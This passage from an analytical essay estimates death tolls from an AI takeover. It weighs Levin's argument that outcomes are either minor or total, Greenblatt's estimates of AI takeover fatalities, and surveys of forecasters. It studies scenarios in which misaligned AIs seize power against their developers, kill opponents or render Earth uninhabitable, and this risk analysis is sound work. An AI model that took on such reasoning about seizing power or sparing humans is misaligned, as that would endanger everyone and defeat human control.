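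The timing of the opposition could matter more than its strength. While companies and governments still need human workers, a general strike can stop a country within days. If the opposition became strong only after machines had taken over most of their work, a strike might change very little.

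## Is an outcome between failure and total defeat likely?

A general strike works as a defence up to a point and then fails. The researcher John Clark Levin thinks most human defences against a hostile superintelligence would behave the same way. He therefore expects such an AI to kill either relatively few people or everyone, with little chance of anything in between.

His argument starts from the idea that complex systems, such as a body, a company or a power grid, can compensate for many failures. Harm stays low until they can no longer compensate, and then it jumps. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive, but if hospitals fill up and factories close, deaths could rise more than tenfold. In a war against a genocidal enemy, an army can protect most civilians until it loses, and massacres may follow quickly.

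Levin thinks armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains would protect people from a superintelligence in the same way. Either people would detect and defeat the AI early, or it would overwhelm these defences and nothing would stop it from killing everyone.

He adds that people would fight desperately against an AI that was wrecking the planet, so it couldn't safely kill billions and leave the rest alone. He also thinks killing about half of humanity would take an unusual combination of power and intentions. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

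### A model with a breaking point

A small change to the repair model used earlier for the CrowdStrike and NotPetya recoveries can produce such a jump. In that model, people repaired 10% of the broken machines every day, however many were broken. Suppose instead that repair crews need both working power and working phones, so they slow down as more machines fail. If w is the share of machines still working, the crews repair a share 0.1 × w² of the broken ones each day, and the attacker retakes a share a of the working ones. Repairs and losses balance when

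0.1 × w × (1 − w) = a

| Share of working machines retaken each day | Share working if repair speed is fixed | Share working if repair speed depends on w |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 89% |
| 2% | 83% | 72% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 50% |
| 3% | 77% | 0% |

The product w × (1 − w) is at most a quarter, so if the attacker retakes more than 2.5% a day, repairs can never catch up and eventually nothing works, which is the kind of jump Levin describes.

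The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two limits to his argument. A range of attacks would leave even a system with a breaking point badly damaged but still running. A little outside help can also prevent the collapse. If crews from elsewhere repair 1% of the broken machines a day regardless of local conditions, then at the 3% rate the share working settles at about 61% instead of zero.

### Defences that partly failed

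In March 2020, COVID-19 filled the hospitals of Bergamo in northern Italy, and deaths in the province rose to nearly seven times their usual number. This supports Levin's claim about a jump. But a lockdown cut infections, hospitals elsewhere took some of the patients, and deaths returned to roughly normal within a few months. About 6,000 more people than usual had died, or around 0.5% of the population.

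The 1918 influenza pandemic better shows what happens with hardly any medical defence, because doctors had no antibiotics, antiviral drugs or ventilators. It killed perhaps 1% to 5% of the world's population. When hospitals fail, the death rate rises to that of the untreated disease, which is usually far below 100%. An engineered disease might be much deadlier, but then the toll would be due more to the disease itself than to the failure of hospitals.

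Power grids can also fail partially, sometimes by their operators' choice. In February 2021 the Texas grid came within five minutes of a complete collapse that could have lasted weeks. Its operators prevented the collapse by cutting off millions of customers, which caused the deadly outages described earlier but kept most of the grid running.

Strong evidence supports the genocide analogy. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica in July 1995 and killed about 8,000 men and boys within days. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militias murdered perhaps three-quarters of the country's Tutsi in about 100 days. But the killing stopped when a rebel army defeated the government. The Soviet Union won the Second World War despite losing about one in seven of its people, including millions of civilians behind German lines.

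In most of these cases, recovery depended on people or territory that the disaster hadn't reached. A superintelligence that attacked everywhere at once might leave no such refuge, and Levin's argument is much stronger for that kind of attack.

If countries can fail separately, the world could partly collapse even though each country either collapses or holds. Suppose 100 countries each have an independent 50% chance of collapse. The chance that between 40 and 60 collapse is about 96%. But if a single common flaw decides the outcome for all 100, either none collapse or all do. The comparison with airliners assumes this kind of shared outcome, since everyone on board is in the same crash.

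People might also defeat an AI only after a long war, or by a shutdown that itself killed millions.

Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant alive under its control. But 1% of humanity is 82 million people, about as many as died in the Second World War. His "relatively few deaths" category would include every estimate given above for cars, robots and hospitals, as well as a long American blackout that killed several million people. Even if he is right that a death toll between 1% and 99% is unlikely, a severe outcome could still be fairly likely.

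### How many people would die after a takeover?

Levin was answering *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, guesses that if AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

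He uses "takeover" to mean that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. His question therefore assumes that people have lost control and can't get it back, which excludes outcomes that are only severe. The 50% is an estimate of deaths in a decisive outcome, not of deaths from a loss of control in general. If a loss of control had a 10% chance of ending in takeover, the estimate would apply only to that 10%.

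Greenblatt considers three causes of death, the largest of which is industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or otherwise make the Earth uninhabitable. He gives this a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. The AIs might also want people dead or drastically altered, which he thinks has a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, a weaker AI might need to kill many opponents to take over. He guesses the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average if industrial expansion didn't cause extinction.

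Putting these together, he gets a 25% chance that everyone dies, and an average toll of 35% in the remaining cases:

25% + (75% × 35%) = about 51%

The main reason an AI might spare people is that it would give up very little by doing so. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually collect from space by well under a billionth, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare them.

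An AI could have such a preference, or it might expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for keeping people alive. It might also need human allies for a while. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at 85%, and the chance that a weak motive wouldn't be enough at 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%. A weak motive might not be enough if the AI was impatient, or was racing against other AIs that wouldn't slow down.

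*But why would the AI kill us?* makes the opposing case that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all life that began on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with complete power and no motive to protect people would kill them all. The disagreement is about whether an AI would be that indifferent.

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that people who value something slightly don't normally spend a small share of their budget on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit money on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that would lead the AI to give up a small amount of resources even if it could use them to get a great deal of something else. People do sometimes care in this way, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. A reader on Redwood Research's website estimated at most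 a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25%. With his other estimates unchanged, the total chance of extinction after a takeover would be about a third.

Levin's own estimate is that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. You get the same number by taking only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and assuming that the middle group loses half its population:

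(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = about 89%

If that is how he calculated it, he left out any takeover that killed less than 1% of people. A coup carried out through existing officials might kill that few, and including such cases would lower the average a lot. So part of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from differences in what each of them counts as a takeover.

### How do forecasters divide the odds?

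From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about the largest threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the participants' median forecasts. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

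| Group and date | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

By these figures, disasters that stop short of extinction account for about three-quarters of the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and four-fifths of the superforecasters'. Both groups apparently expected the middle outcomes that Levin considers rare. But the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, which is under 2% of the first figure. They thought an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to cause extinction, so they partly shared his intuition.

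The ratios are rough because the median forecasts on the two questions may come from different people. Other groups give very different ratios. Hadshar lists forecasts from the website Metaculus of 3.99% for catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction by 2100, a ratio of 48%. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the chances that a superintelligence would kill a billion people and that it would kill everyone were both 5%, which implies no chance of an outcome in between.

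A middle outcome in the tournament also isn't necessarily severe in the sense used here, because neither question covered whether the survivors would regain control.

A smaller follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, came closer to addressing this question. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks discussing their differences. They forecast the likelihood of extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

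By the end, the median sceptic gave this a 0.12% chance by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population, the groups were much closer, at 30% and 40%. They disagreed partly about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. A permanent takeover that left most people alive and the economy running wouldn't have counted as an unrecoverable collapse.

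In the original tournament, four months of discussion also barely changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

### What has changed since 2022?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

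Across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts were also right to worry more about extinction.

A better reason to revise the superforecasters' low numbers is that they depended on when powerful AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that superforecasters who answered a later survey had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% assuming artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore push both groups' forecasts up, though it is largely unclear how the increase would divide between extinction and lesser catastrophes.

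The tournament's two AI questions also left out disasters that killed less than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes questions about both a disaster at that 10% threshold and a smaller AI harm event.

Another survey from that year used a much lower threshold. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to MIT Sloan, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of these risks if nobody took further precautions, and for five even with reasonable precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the period for these estimates as five years.

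The experts seem to think disasters far short of extinction are quite likely. But a catastrophe in this survey meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a wave of fraud that killed nobody could qualify. Many of the survey's 24 risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, also don't involve a rogue AI.

### Carlini's three-day question

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has asked forecasters to predict the largest X for which an AI system causes X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars in damage, within three days. The AI must be the primary cause. If an engineer reviews and approves an AI's faulty bridge design, the collapse doesn't count, because it is the engineer's fault.

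*Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a small play-money market on Manifold, covers the period to 2027. It showed a 64% chance that the worst event would stay below 100 deaths or $100 million in damage. The three highest ranges, which start at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths (or $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in damage), each had a 5% chance.

Those odds don't show a gap in the middle, but they may be equal for such different disasters only because hardly anyone had bet on them. Carlini's scale also treats $1 billion in damage as equal to 1,000 deaths, or $1 million a life, which is 20 times the value Apollo Research used. Financial damage is therefore much more likely than deaths to produce a high score soon. The three-day limit suits a cyberattack or a mass car crash but would miss most of the deaths in a pandemic or a long blackout.

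### What can past events tell us?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, published on Open Philanthropy's website, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for a superhuman AI, including the arrival of newly capable species, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, known extinction threats and defective products.

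For inventions that once seemed threatening, he uses a standard formula that gives a probability above zero even for something that has never happened:

estimated chance = (extinctions so far + 0.5) / (inventions so far + 1)

The formula gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, after 81 threatening inventions and no extinctions, and about 6% after seven. Freitas-Groff's own estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on which inventions he groups together. Because there are no extinctions to count, the 0.5 comes entirely from the starting assumption, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

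Across all the classes, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages between about 16% and 26%. He concludes that AI control is likely to be much more extensive than the odds of extinction suggest, and that the risk of permanent disempowerment should lie between the two.

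This gives some support to the idea that AI could gain a lot of power without killing everyone. But a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover. Governments and corporations already control a large share of the world's resources, yet people can still vote a government out or break up a company. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and warns against treating it as definitive.

None of these forecasts is based on a case of an AI killing even 1,000 people in an attack, let alone 10% of humanity. The individual guesses Axios collected are even further apart than the tournament's. AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

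The tournament's sample also has problems. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI deaths. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that about half of the experts in the whole tournament dropped out, and that 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in these risks.

The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.
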